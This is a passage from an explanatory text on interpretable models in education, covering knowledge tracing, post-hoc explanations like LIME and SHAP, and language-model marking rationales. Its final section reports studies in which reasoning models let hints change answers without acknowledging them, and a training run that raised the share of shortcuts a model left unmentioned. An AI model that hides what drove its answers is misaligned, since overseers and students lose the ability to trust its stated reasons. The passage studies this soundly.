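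Pradhan and colleagues warn that different parameter values can explain the same data equally well. If a second developer sets initial mastery and guess both to 0.3 and leaves the other two parameters alone, both versions predict that 48% of a class will get the first exercise right and 52% the second, and they predict the same class average for every later exercise. But after one right answer, the second version estimates Maya's mastery at 0.61 instead of 0.775. We can't tell from class averages which version is right. Individual students' sequences of answers may help, if there are enough of them. StanBKT, the software Pradhan and colleagues developed, estimates a range of plausible values for each parameter, which at least shows how uncertain those values are.

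People also decide which exercises count as "adding fractions" before the calculation, and choose the cutoff of 0.95 to apply after it. If some of the exercises are long word problems, a poor reader's estimate for fractions will fall. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, compared the effects of the same cutoff on different models. With a cutoff of 0.80 on one set of American maths data, students moved on in 89% of cases under BKT and in 11% under a neural network. The network estimates the chance that the next answer will be right, rather than the chance that the student has mastered the skill. Even if Maya had certainly mastered fractions, she would slip one time in ten, so her chance of a right answer would never exceed 0.9. A school that switched to predicted answers and kept its cutoff of 0.95 would never let her move on.

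### Ten years of comparisons with neural networks

Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) is the main alternative to Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). It uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a student's answers in order and carries information from each one to the next. DKT models all skills together, while classic BKT models each one separately. For 50 skills, BKT has 200 parameters and DKT has about 250,000.

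Researchers usually compare the two by AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the probability that the model had given a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

In 2015, the developers of DKT reported an AUC of 0.86 on data from ASSISTments, an American maths platform, against 0.67 for BKT. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, found that much of this gap had little to do with deep learning. The two scores had apparently been calculated differently, and BKT reached 0.73 when they used the same method for both. It reached 0.83 when they added a fifth parameter to represent forgetting. When they also added an estimate of each student's general ability and an algorithm that regroups exercises into skills, BKT did about as well as DKT on average across four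 datasets.

Classic BKT can't represent a student who knew a skill last week and has since lost it, so it has to treat a run of wrong answers as slips or as evidence that earlier right answers were lucky. Khajah and colleagues overstate this weakness when they say that, without forgetting, even a long run of wrong answers can't change BKT's conclusion that a student has learned a skill. In Maya's case, one wrong answer lowers the estimate from 0.945 to 0.716.

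Some of the extensions also make BKT harder to read. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) objects that these extensions can depend on algorithm-defined skills. A teacher can do little with a low score on "skill 14" if nobody can say what its exercises have in common. A forgetting rate doesn't have this problem, and on the ASSISTments data it was enough to bring BKT within 0.03 of DKT.

Later studies help to explain the networks' remaining advantage. In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) used ASSISTments data from 2019 to 2024. DKT was far ahead on a student's first attempt at a skill, but its lead had shrunk to 0.02 by the eighth. BKT gives every student the same starting estimate for a skill, whereas DKT can already use their answers on other skills.

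This suggests that the networks do better partly because they get more information. Saputra (2026), in *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, tested this by giving a neural network and a simpler formula the same record of each student's last 20 answers. The formula was a logistic model, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, and it took account of the order of the answers. Its predictions were very slightly more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.1739 compared with 0.1751 for the network.

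The table compares AUC scores across these studies. Performance factors analysis (PFA), another readable model, predicts a student's next answer from the number of right and wrong answers the student has already given.

| Study and data | Readable model | Neural network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khajah and colleagues, ASSISTments | 0.83 (extended BKT) | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| The same, engineering course | 0.75 (extended BKT) | 0.76 | 0.01 |
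| The same, Spanish exercises | 0.846 (extended BKT) | 0.836 | −0.010 |
| The same, simulated students | 0.80 (extended BKT) | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Meng and colleagues, ASSISTments | 0.709 (PFA) | 0.750 | 0.041 |
| The same, Korean test preparation | 0.623 (PFA) | 0.628 | 0.005 |
| The same, database course | 0.711 (PFA) | 0.772 | 0.061 |
| The same, Taiwanese maths practice | 0.672 (PFA) | 0.701 | 0.029 |
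| Saputra, corrected ASSISTments data | 0.695 (PFA with answers on other skills) | 0.732 | 0.037 |
| Zhang and colleagues, first attempt | 0.482 (BKT) | 0.635 | 0.153 |
| The same, eighth attempt | 0.741 (BKT) | 0.760 | 0.019 |

There is usually a trade-off, but it is small once a student has answered a few questions. A lead of 0.03 means that out of 100 pairs of right and wrong answers, the network puts three more in the correct order. A careless comparison can make the gap look much bigger. On ASSISTments data from 2009, plain BKT scored 0.73 in Khajah and colleagues' study, 0.67 in Saputra's and only 0.57 in Meng and colleagues'. The studies used different versions and samples of the data, but that spread is still larger than any of the networks' leads in the table. Meng and colleagues' BKT did barely better than guessing on two other datasets, so they probably fitted it poorly.

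Larger models do not necessarily perform better either. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) found that DKT predicted students' answers better than the language models it tested, including Llama 3 8B. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) also reports that specialised models outperform language models at knowledge tracing. Llama 3 8B is small and old, though, so its result is weak evidence of how the best current models would perform.

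All these studies measure how well a model predicts a student's next answer, but a teacher wants to know what the student will still be able to do in a test. The literature review in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) includes one study in which BKT predicted later test scores better than DKT, and another in which a very simple baseline beat most knowledge-tracing models.

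Khalid and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each model chose exercises for 1,000 simulated students and decided when to stop. BKT and PFA never stopped before a student had mastered both skills. DKT stopped too early in 24% of cases, and in most runs the researchers had to cut it off after 30 exercises. PFA may have had an advantage, because the simulated students followed a logistic formula much like its own. The simulation doesn't show that readability helps people. When 12 human teachers made the choices instead, their students reached mastery about as quickly with DKT.

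### Risk scores and readable networks

Early-warning systems fit Rudin's description better than tutoring systems do, because they use columns of data such as grades and absences. But Rudin's examples come mainly from criminal justice, credit and electricity supply, and predicting a pupil's next answer is a different task from predicting graduation years ahead. A state would have to test the claim on its own pupils. Nevada could fit a short formula to the same earlier cohorts that Infinite Campus used and publish the results of both models. If both flagged the same number of pupils, but the vendor's model flagged 62 of every 100 who later failed to graduate on time and the formula flagged 60, the state would have to decide whether identifying two more pupils in every 100 was worth using a score that no principal could explain.

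Some researchers try to make neural networks more readable without sacrificing performance. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) began with models of more than 100,000 students on 26 online courses and found that different methods of explaining a finished model disagreed about the same students. Swamy then developed networks that are interpretable by design. One of them, InterpretCC, contains several smaller networks and uses only some of them for each prediction. It also uses few inputs, which keeps the explanation short. Swamy reports that this does not reduce performance.

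InterpretCC is readable in a weaker sense than BKT. Its explanation might accurately show a teacher that the network used only a student's quiz attempts to make a prediction. But she couldn't work through the calculation, as Maya's teacher can with BKT, or tell from the explanation how much one more attempt would change the result.

### Showing students their own learner model

A readable model helps students only if they can see it. An *open learner model* shows students what tutoring software has inferred about them. Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis (2018) distinguish three kinds in *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning*. Students can look at the estimates in a *scrutable* model, dispute them with the software in a *negotiable* one, and change them directly in an *editable* one.

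Skill bars are a common form of scrutable model. Conati and colleagues describe a tutor by Long and Aleven that draws a bar for each skill from its BKT estimate. Students must judge their own knowledge before they can see how the problem they just finished changed the bars. A student who expected a full bar and gets a short one has a reason to ask what went wrong, but she can't find out from the bar alone, because it doesn't show which answers lowered it or what the slip and guess parameters are.

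Mabbott and Bull's negotiable model goes further by letting a student who disagrees with an estimate propose a different one. The software then shows her the evidence for its own estimate, such as earlier answers that suggest a misconception. If she still disagrees, she can answer targeted questions to show that she is right. If Maya did this with a BKT estimate of 0.17, three right answers in a row would raise it to 0.97, and she wouldn't need to wait for a teacher or understand Bayes' rule.

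Giving students complete control works less well. In Mabbott and Bull's study, students liked the editable model least, because they didn't trust their own judgement and expected guidance from the system. Also, if Maya set her mastery of fractions to exactly 1, classic BKT would treat every later mistake as a slip and never lower the estimate. Developers could prevent this by capping her entry at 0.95 or treating her opinion as one more piece of evidence.

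### Replaying the evidence in TARDIS

TARDIS used an open learner model for job interview skills, which are harder to define than adding fractions. *The TARDIS framework* describes it as a simulation game for practising interviews, aimed at young people not in employment, education or training and the associations that help them find work. A virtual recruiter asked the questions while the program recorded the trainee's gaze, gestures, posture and voice. From these signals, the program used machine learning to judge aspects of the trainee's behaviour, such as whether they spoke fluently or with enough energy.

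Afterwards, the trainee saw a summary in pie charts and could replay the interview along a timeline, which showed the signals and the program's interpretation of them beside the recording. Advisers used the same material to discuss the interview with trainees. Conati and colleagues report that in a trial with 28 students aged 16 to 18, those who had this display improved significantly on key behaviours.

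The replay let trainees check a judgement without understanding the model behind it. Suppose the program marks a trainee down for looking away two minutes into the interview. She watches that moment and sees that she was reading the job description on the table. Comparing the judgement with the recording in this way would work just as well if the model were a huge neural network. It works less well for a judgement like "low energy", because the recording doesn't show how loud or lively a voice has to be, or whose voices the standard was based on. TARDIS had an open learner model in the sense that trainees could see its assessments, but that didn't make the machine learning behind them interpretable.

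The replay did not make TARDIS accountable in Bovens's sense either. Trainees could look at the assessments but not change them. A sympathetic adviser could agree that an assessment was wrong and tell the trainee to ignore it, but it would still stand. Trainees could find good evidence for a complaint in the replay, but nobody had a duty to respond.

This hardly matters for a practice interview, where a wrong judgement leads to little more than bad advice for the trainee. If a college used the same software to select applicants, it would need someone who had to respond to each disputed judgement and could remove it from the applicant's record. The developers would also have to answer for patterns in the complaints, for instance if the program kept misreading applicants who avoid eye contact because they are autistic. Negotiating with the software can't replace this, because the developers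 decide what evidence it accepts. Maya can use negotiation to prove that she knows how to add fractions, but not to argue that the questions are unfair.

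## Explanations computed after a prediction

A school that has bought a neural network can't read the reasons for a prediction from the network's parameters, but it can run a second program that computes an explanation after each prediction. Most such programs produce a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. The three kinds described here can work just by feeding records into the model and looking at its predictions, so a school could use them even if the vendor kept the parameters secret, as long as the vendor let it run the model on invented records.

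Suppose an early-warning network puts Leo's risk of failing a course at 0.70, and his school flags every student at 0.50 or above. Leo has attended 60% of classes and passed 4 of 10 quizzes.

### LIME: a simple formula that fits near one student

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME. It replaces the network with a simple formula that only has to be right about students who resemble Leo. The software would explain his prediction like this:

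1. It invents thousands of students by changing the values in Leo's record. One has 65% attendance and 4 quizzes passed, and another has 60% and 5.
2. It runs the network on each invented student. These two get risks of 0.67 and 0.62.
3. It weights the invented students by how close they are to Leo. A common rule is weight = e^(−*d*²/σ²), where *d* is the distance from Leo and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. A student at a distance of half σ gets a weight of 0.78, and one at twice σ gets 0.02.
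4. It fits a simple formula to the network's predictions, in which errors on heavily weighted students count most. The formula is usually a weighted sum with a limit on the number of features.

The result for Leo might be:

risk ≈ 0.70 − 0.006 × (attendance − 60) − 0.08 × (quizzes passed − 4)

Leo's teacher can read this formula as easily as the physics formula, but it describes the network's behaviour only for students similar to Leo. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the network's predictions vary in a complicated way even among those students, there may be no weighted sum that describes them faithfully. The software can at least measure how closely its formula matches the network's predictions for the invented students, and a school could ask to see that figure beside each explanation.

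### SHAP: sharing out the gap from the average

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In SHAP the members are features, and the winnings are the difference between one student's prediction and the average prediction. For Leo, the software needs four numbers:

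| What the software uses from Leo's record | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the average over all students) | 0.20 |
| Attendance only | 0.30 |
| Quiz marks only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 |

The credit for each feature depends on which one the software adds first. If it starts with attendance, the risk rises from 0.20 to 0.30, so attendance gets 0.10, and quiz marks get the remaining 0.40. If it starts with quiz marks, they get 0.20 and attendance gets 0.30. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

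attendance: (0.10 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.20

quiz marks: (0.40 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.30

The contributions of attendance and quiz marks add up to 0.50, the full gap between Leo's risk and the average. Attendance alone adds 0.10 and quiz marks alone add 0.20. The other 0.20 comes from their combination, and the rule splits it equally between them. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties.

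A network can't make a prediction with the quiz marks missing, so to get the figure for "attendance only", the usual version of SHAP keeps Leo's attendance, fills in the quiz marks of other students one after another, and averages the predictions. Two features need four figures, but the number doubles with every extra feature, so 70 features would need about 10²¹. A common version called KernelSHAP therefore uses a random sample of combinations and estimates the rest.

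LIME estimates how a model's prediction for a student would change if the student's record were slightly different, while SHAP divides the difference between that prediction and the average prediction across students among the items in the record.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to a student's record that would change the prediction. Leo's might be "with two more quizzes passed, the system would not have flagged you". The software finds it by searching for altered records that the network puts on the other side of the threshold. If the network gives a student with 60% attendance and 6 quizzes passed a risk of 0.48, the explanation correctly describes the network. The LIME formula only approximates the network and would give that student a risk of 0.54, from which a reader would wrongly conclude that two more quizzes weren't enough.

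There is usually more than one such change. In the physics system, Ana's predicted mark was 45 and she needed 50. She could reach it with 10 more points for physics knowledge or about 17 more for problem-solving, but the formula doesn't show which is easier. A program called DiCE looks for several altered records at once, favoring those that change the prediction, stay close to the student's own record and differ from one another. Another program, CEM, can look for what has to be absent from a record for the prediction to stay the same.

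### Five methods and the same students

In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods agree. They used logs from five online courses run by EPFL, a university in Lausanne, between 2013 and 2015. Two were versions of a signal processing course, and the others covered geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. The researchers removed students whose marks in the first two weeks already made failure almost certain, which left 19,805 students.

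For each course they trained a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the weeks forwards and backwards. It predicted whether a student would pass from 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as time spent on videos and number of clicks at weekends. Its accuracy, averaged over passing and failing students, was above 90% in every course. However, it used data from the whole course, so a school couldn't expect the same accuracy from an early warning.

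The researchers then used LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE and CEM to explain the predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had passed. They scaled each feature's importance from 0 to 1, ignoring whether it had raised or lowered the prediction. The two versions of SHAP gave very similar results and DiCE came fairly close, but CEM and especially LIME differed from the rest. In one signal processing course, LIME gave no importance to the early weeks, while CEM picked out several things students did in week 1. Together, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features.

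When the researchers plotted the importance scores for all the courses, the points clustered by method rather than by course. The choice of method affected the explanation more than the course did, even though the subjects included African cities and microcontrollers.

Part of this disagreement arises because LIME and SHAP measure different quantities, a slope and a share, which remain different even when put on the same scale. LIME also keeps only a few features by design. But a teacher would see only a list of reasons, and the list would depend on a choice made by whoever installed the software. Explanations also disagree outside education. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0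 means no relation.

Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is right. Swamy and colleagues tried to find out using the order of topics in the signal processing course. Students need week 4's material for week 5, so the researchers expected a good explanation of week 5 marks to include what students did in week 4. All three methods they tried partly met this expectation, but the results were mixed for week 9, which depends on weeks 5 and 6. The test is doubtful, as the researchers partly concede, because it checks the explanation against how people learn, and a faithful explanation should leave out week 4 if the network ignores it.

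### Educators and the decoy

In a second study, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting the Explainers*, asked people to judge the explanations. They interviewed 26 university educators in technical subjects, using the first five interviews as a pilot and reporting results from the other 21. Each person saw charts for two courses, with one explanation from LIME, one from SHAP and a decoy, all under neutral labels. The researchers had made the decoy from a counterfactual method and deliberately put errors in it, by presenting signs of passing as signs of failing. Asked which explanation they trusted most, the educators chose as follows:

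| Course | SHAP | LIME | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The decoy got 12 of the 42 votes, slightly fewer than the 14 expected if everyone had chosen at random. Only 3 of the 21 educators picked the same method for both courses. Given how popular each method was in each course, we would expect about four to do so if their two choices were unrelated.

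There is only thin evidence for Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that the educators trusted whichever explanation matched their existing beliefs. Before seeing the charts, the educators had named the features they thought most important, and these agreed with the explanation they later chose in only about 26% of cases. The study does show that experienced teachers can't reliably spot a false explanation by looking at it. The educators saw averages over many students and couldn't run the network themselves, so they could judge only whether a chart was plausible. Some user studies of LIME rely on the same kind of choice, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025).

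Even so, 18 of the 21 educators thought of at least one way to improve a course from what the researchers showed them, such as spreading the quizzes out more evenly. These may be good ideas, but they don't show that the charts were right, because a wrong chart can also prompt a good idea.

### Instability

Swamy followed up these results in a 2025 thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, by training the same type of network five times on the same course data, changing only the random starting parameters. The five networks were almost equally accurate, but CEM's explanations of their predictions differed greatly. For one signal processing course, the time students spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one network and 0.00 in another.

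CEM may have been right about both networks. Two networks can make the same predictions in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports the same pattern outside education. In 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets, models that made equivalent predictions still got different attributions, mainly when they were different kinds of model. If a school retrains its network, a student could therefore get new reasons for an unchanged prediction. The new reasons might be accurate, but they would show that the old ones described the earlier network rather than the student.

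LIME and KernelSHAP can also give somewhat different numbers when run twice on the same student and network, because LIME generates its artificial students at random and KernelSHAP samples its combinations at random. In Swamy's thesis, repeating the run made little difference for CEM but a lot for LIME and SHAP. Swamy also trained the networks on student records altered to mislead them, a standard way to make a network less sensitive to small changes. This made CEM's explanations more consistent in some courses, but it didn't do the same for LIME and SHAP.

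Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise for 120 people in American census data, using one fixed model that predicted income. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP. Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, a routine step in preparing data. Depending on the bands, this made the SHAP attribution for age much larger or smaller for 45% to 94% of people without changing their predicted class. But the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three were typically identical. A school that recorded attendance in bands could expect similar results, so showing Leo which features mattered most would be safer than telling him that attendance contributed exactly 0.20.

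Operators can reduce the noise in an explanation by drawing more samples. They can remove it by using the same random numbers each time, but the explanation can then be wrong in the same way on every run.

### The choice of baseline

Leo's attributions add up to 0.50 because the software compared him with the average student. If it compared him with someone else, the attributions would change, even though Leo and the network stayed the same.

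With the physics formula, for example, Ana loses 15 marks for her 40 in physics knowledge and 3 for her 50 in problem-solving when she is compared with the average student. If the college instead compares her with students in a support class who average 40 on both, physics knowledge contributes nothing and problem-solving adds 3 marks. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but the first suggests that she should work on physics knowledge and the second suggests that she has no particular weakness there.

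Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including zero for every feature, the population average and a sample of the training data. They argue that anyone who reports an attribution should state which baseline they used. Zero would be a strange baseline for Leo because it would compare him with a student who never came to class and never passed a quiz. A school's choice of baseline is partly a decision about fairness, because "worse than the average student" and "worse than other students with your earlier grades" are different things to tell a pupil.

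### Correlated features

Students who come to class more often tend to do better in quizzes. When SHAP combines one student's attendance with another's quiz marks, it can create a record of a student who never came to class but passed every in-class quiz. The network was not trained on such records, so its predictions for them may be close to arbitrary, but they still count towards Leo's explanation. LIME has the same problem when it changes features independently of one another. Patel cites work by Slack and others showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but makes unbiased predictions on the unrealistic records that LIME and SHAP use, so that their explanations make the model look fair.

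Another version of SHAP avoids impossible students by filling in quiz marks only from students whose attendance is like Leo's. But this can give credit to a feature that the network never uses. Suppose a network looks only at quiz marks and gives a risk of 0.60 to students with low marks and 0.20 to those with high marks. Half of all students have low marks, so the average risk is 0.40. Among students with poor attendance, three-quarters have low marks. For a student with low marks and poor attendance, the two versions give:

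| | Attendance | Quiz marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in from all students | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Filling in from students with similar values | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The second version gives attendance 0.05 because poor attendance is evidence of low marks, even though the network would make the same prediction if her attendance were perfect. If the feature were her postcode, a parent might conclude that the school was using it against her.

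Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions always agree only when the features are independent of one another, which features in school records rarely are. The first version is better for an appeal because it gives a score of zero to any feature the network doesn't use. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes a different approach, giving one score to a group of correlated features. A school might then tell Leo how much "taking part in class" mattered without claiming to separate the effects of attendance and in-class quizzes.

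### What the impossibility theorems prove

Leo will probably want to know how his risk would change if he came to class more often. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that an attribution, such as 0.20 for attendance, may be no better than a guess at answering this kind of question.

If a network uses only attendance, SHAP attributes the whole difference between a student's predicted risk and the average to attendance. For a student with 60% attendance, a predicted risk of 0.50 and an average of 0.30 give an attribution of 0.20. The attribution is the same whether the predicted risk falls steadily as attendance rises above 60% or, oddly, rises until 65% and only then falls. It therefore shows that the student's predicted risk is above average, but not whether higher attendance would raise or lower it.

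The theorem extends this to networks with many features. It says that a user who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the prediction responds when a feature changes slightly. This covers whether a small increase would raise or lower the prediction, and whether the prediction would change at all. It rests on three assumptions:

- The method is *complete*, which means that the attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. It is also *linear*, which means that if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends on its own effect alone. SHAP meets both conditions.
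- The feature can vary around the student's own value, and the baseline includes some values outside that small range. For Leo, at least some students must have attendance well away from 60%.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to take almost any shape far from the student. Neural networks of a reasonable size qualify, but a formula like the physics one doesn't.

The proof keeps the network's behaviour the same for students similar to Leo and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. This is possible because a complete method depends on the baseline, and so on how the network behaves for students quite unlike Leo.

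The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that every SHAP explanation misleads or that the networks schools use have odd bumps in them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, none from education. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of them. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but the researchers saw no way to know in advance when it would. Sarpong and Commey misreport the theorem as proving that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. SHAP does meet the theorem's requirements, and the problem lies in what people infer from it.

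Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. If Leo wants to know whether 70% attendance would take him below the threshold, the school can change his attendance to 70% in a copy of his record and run the network again. Broader questions take more runs. The researchers calculate that about 20,000, a manageable number for a computer, would be enough to check 10 features for sensitivity to a 5% change, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of catching a real effect, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly.

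### What would help the student

An explanation that is correct about the prediction may still be bad advice. The networks in Swamy and colleagues' studies relied on behaviour such as how early students opened the lecture videos. If early viewers pass more often, a student could lower his predicted risk by opening every video on the first day without watching it. A counterfactual explanation that recommended this would describe the network accurately but wouldn't help him learn the material.

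The network has learned which behaviour correlates with passing, possibly because keen students do both. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions describe causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. The educators in *Trusting the Explainers* found this hard to accept. They wanted to hear that watching more video helps students pass, but the researchers could say only that viewing time was important to the prediction.

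Counterfactual software can also suggest changes that nobody can make. Leo can't now pass the two quizzes he failed in October, and an older student can't become younger. Developers can stop the software from changing some features, but they have to decide which. To find out whether extra quizzes or better attendance would help students like Leo, a school would have to try these changes with some of them and compare their results with those of similar students who continued as before.

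### Finding faults

These methods are most useful to developers looking for mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism, and was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a pattern specific to this collection and would probably have failed on messages from elsewhere.

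An early-warning system could have the same kind of fault. If a college gives evening students ID numbers that start with 9, and evening students fail more often, a network that receives the ID number may learn to use it to predict failure. Its accuracy would look high until the college changed its numbering. A developer who saw "student ID" ranked first in a few explanations would know that something was wrong.

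Instability matters less here because the developer treats the explanation as a lead and can check it, for example by removing the ID number and testing the network again. Researchers also use attributions to look for bias, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME for that purpose. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement between methods as a source of insight into the model. That is reasonable for an engineer who can spend an afternoon finding out why LIME and SHAP differ about Leo, but his teacher, who has 150 students and one chart for each, can't investigate the difference.

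## Reasons written by language models

A language model that marks an essay can also write a *rationale* for the mark in ordinary language, such as "clear argument, but no evidence for the second claim". Most teachers will find this easier to use than a chart of attributions. The rationale reads like a marker's account of her own decision, but it is more generated text, not a record of the calculation that produced the mark, and it can be wrong about why the essay got that mark.

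### How a model produces a mark and a rationale

Suppose Noor writes an essay arguing that her town should keep its library open. Her school sends the essay to a language model, along with a mark scheme out of 6. The model generates "3" and continues, "The essay does not support its claim that closure would harm children." The model draws the score and each later word at random, using probabilities it calculates from all the text so far, so the 3 is part of the input for the sentence that follows. If the model had drawn a 4, it might have praised her structure instead.

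A language model's rationale for a mark could be accurate, because the model can reuse some of the internal values it calculated to produce the mark. But developers mostly train language models to write text that is likely or that people rate highly, and neither kind of training checks whether a stated reason matches those values.

When the score comes first, as it did for Noor, the reasons can't have influenced it. When the reasons come first, they can influence the score, because the network calculates it from text that includes them. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text before a short visible answer, but even then the reasoning may not determine the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal values which found that a model's answer can be set early, while the model goes on generating reasoning.

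A school can also have the model mark separate rubric items and add up the points. *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) gives the instructions for one such system, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, a model since superseded. For each rubric category, the model had to choose exactly one item from a list, and each item had a fixed value. Noor's 3 might consist of 2 out of 2 for structure, 1 out of 2 for language and 0 out of 2 for evidence. These scores accurately show where her total came from, and a teacher can check whether the essay contains any evidence, but they don't explain how the model produced the 0.

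### Two tests of faithfulness

One way to test a rationale is to change the feature it presents as decisive. The rationale for Noor's mark cites a lack of evidence, so a tester could replace a repetitive sentence in her essay with one of the same length that gives the number of children who use the library. The tester then has the model mark each version 20 times, because a single pair of marks could differ by chance. If the average rises from 3.1 to 3.9, the stated reason looks right. If it stays at 3.1, a lack of evidence probably wasn't the reason for the low mark, though the tester should check that the essay doesn't also fail some other requirement for a 4.

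The other test adds an irrelevant note, such as "previous mark: 5", above the essay and leaves the essay unchanged. If the mark goes up and the rationale doesn't mention the note, the rationale has left out a cause of the increase.

Researchers have mostly run the second test on multiple-choice questions. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints such as a suggested answer could change a model's answers without appearing in its written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, both now superseded. When a hint had changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

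In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of model and its training predicted the rate better than its size did. These percentages are rough because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

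A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A keyword search can't establish that, since a short answer leaves out most of the thinking text. The gap still matters to schools because a student would normally see only the answer.

The rest of a model's reasoning can be true even if it fails to mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model can mention a hint that had no effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many steps. In marking, a note about a previous mark of 5 might lead a model to list more of an essay's strengths and fewer of its weaknesses.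 Every strength listed could be real and could help to raise the mark, even though the note determined which ones the model listed.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A company might get a similar result if it trained a marking model until teachers stopped objecting to its rationales.

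### Whether the reasons match the marks

Education researchers have more often judged rationales as pieces of writing. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) trained a small model to give essay scores with reasons, using a larger model's rationales as examples. GPT-4o then compared 1,000 pairs of rationales and rated the small model's at least as accurate in 66.7% of them, where "accurate" meant containing only correct information. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, measured how similar models' reasons were to those of human markers, to find out why their scores differed. Neither comparison shows whether the reasons produced the score, because a model could give the same reasons as an experienced examiner and still base its scores on essay length.

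Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, came closer to testing this by intervening inside 25 open models as they marked answers from an English test for university students in Taiwan. The researchers had another model, Llama 3.3, spoil each of 26 good answers in one respect at a time. For grammar, it changed "Three tours will be given" to "Three tour will be give". The researchers then averaged the difference between a marking model's internal values for the good and spoiled versions to get a "grammar direction", and found directions for five other criteria in the same way. They added one direction at a time to the model's internal values while it marked a spoiled answer.

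If a model judged grammar separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the mark of an answer with spoiled grammar more than adding any other direction. It did raise the mark, but so did the directions for vocabulary and cohesion. On average, the matching direction raised the mark by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of the matching direction's effect. The direction for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect. When a model like these writes "marks lost for grammar", the comment may therefore be true of the essay even if the model made no separate judgement of grammar.

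The models Huang and colleagues tested were small, with at most about 10 billion parameters, and had no training in following instructions. Commercial marking systems may work differently. Most of the 25 models agreed only modestly with human markers, but the seven that agreed best showed the same pattern. The pattern may also come from human markers, who often let their overall impression of an essay affect their marks for separate criteria.

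### Length, style and background

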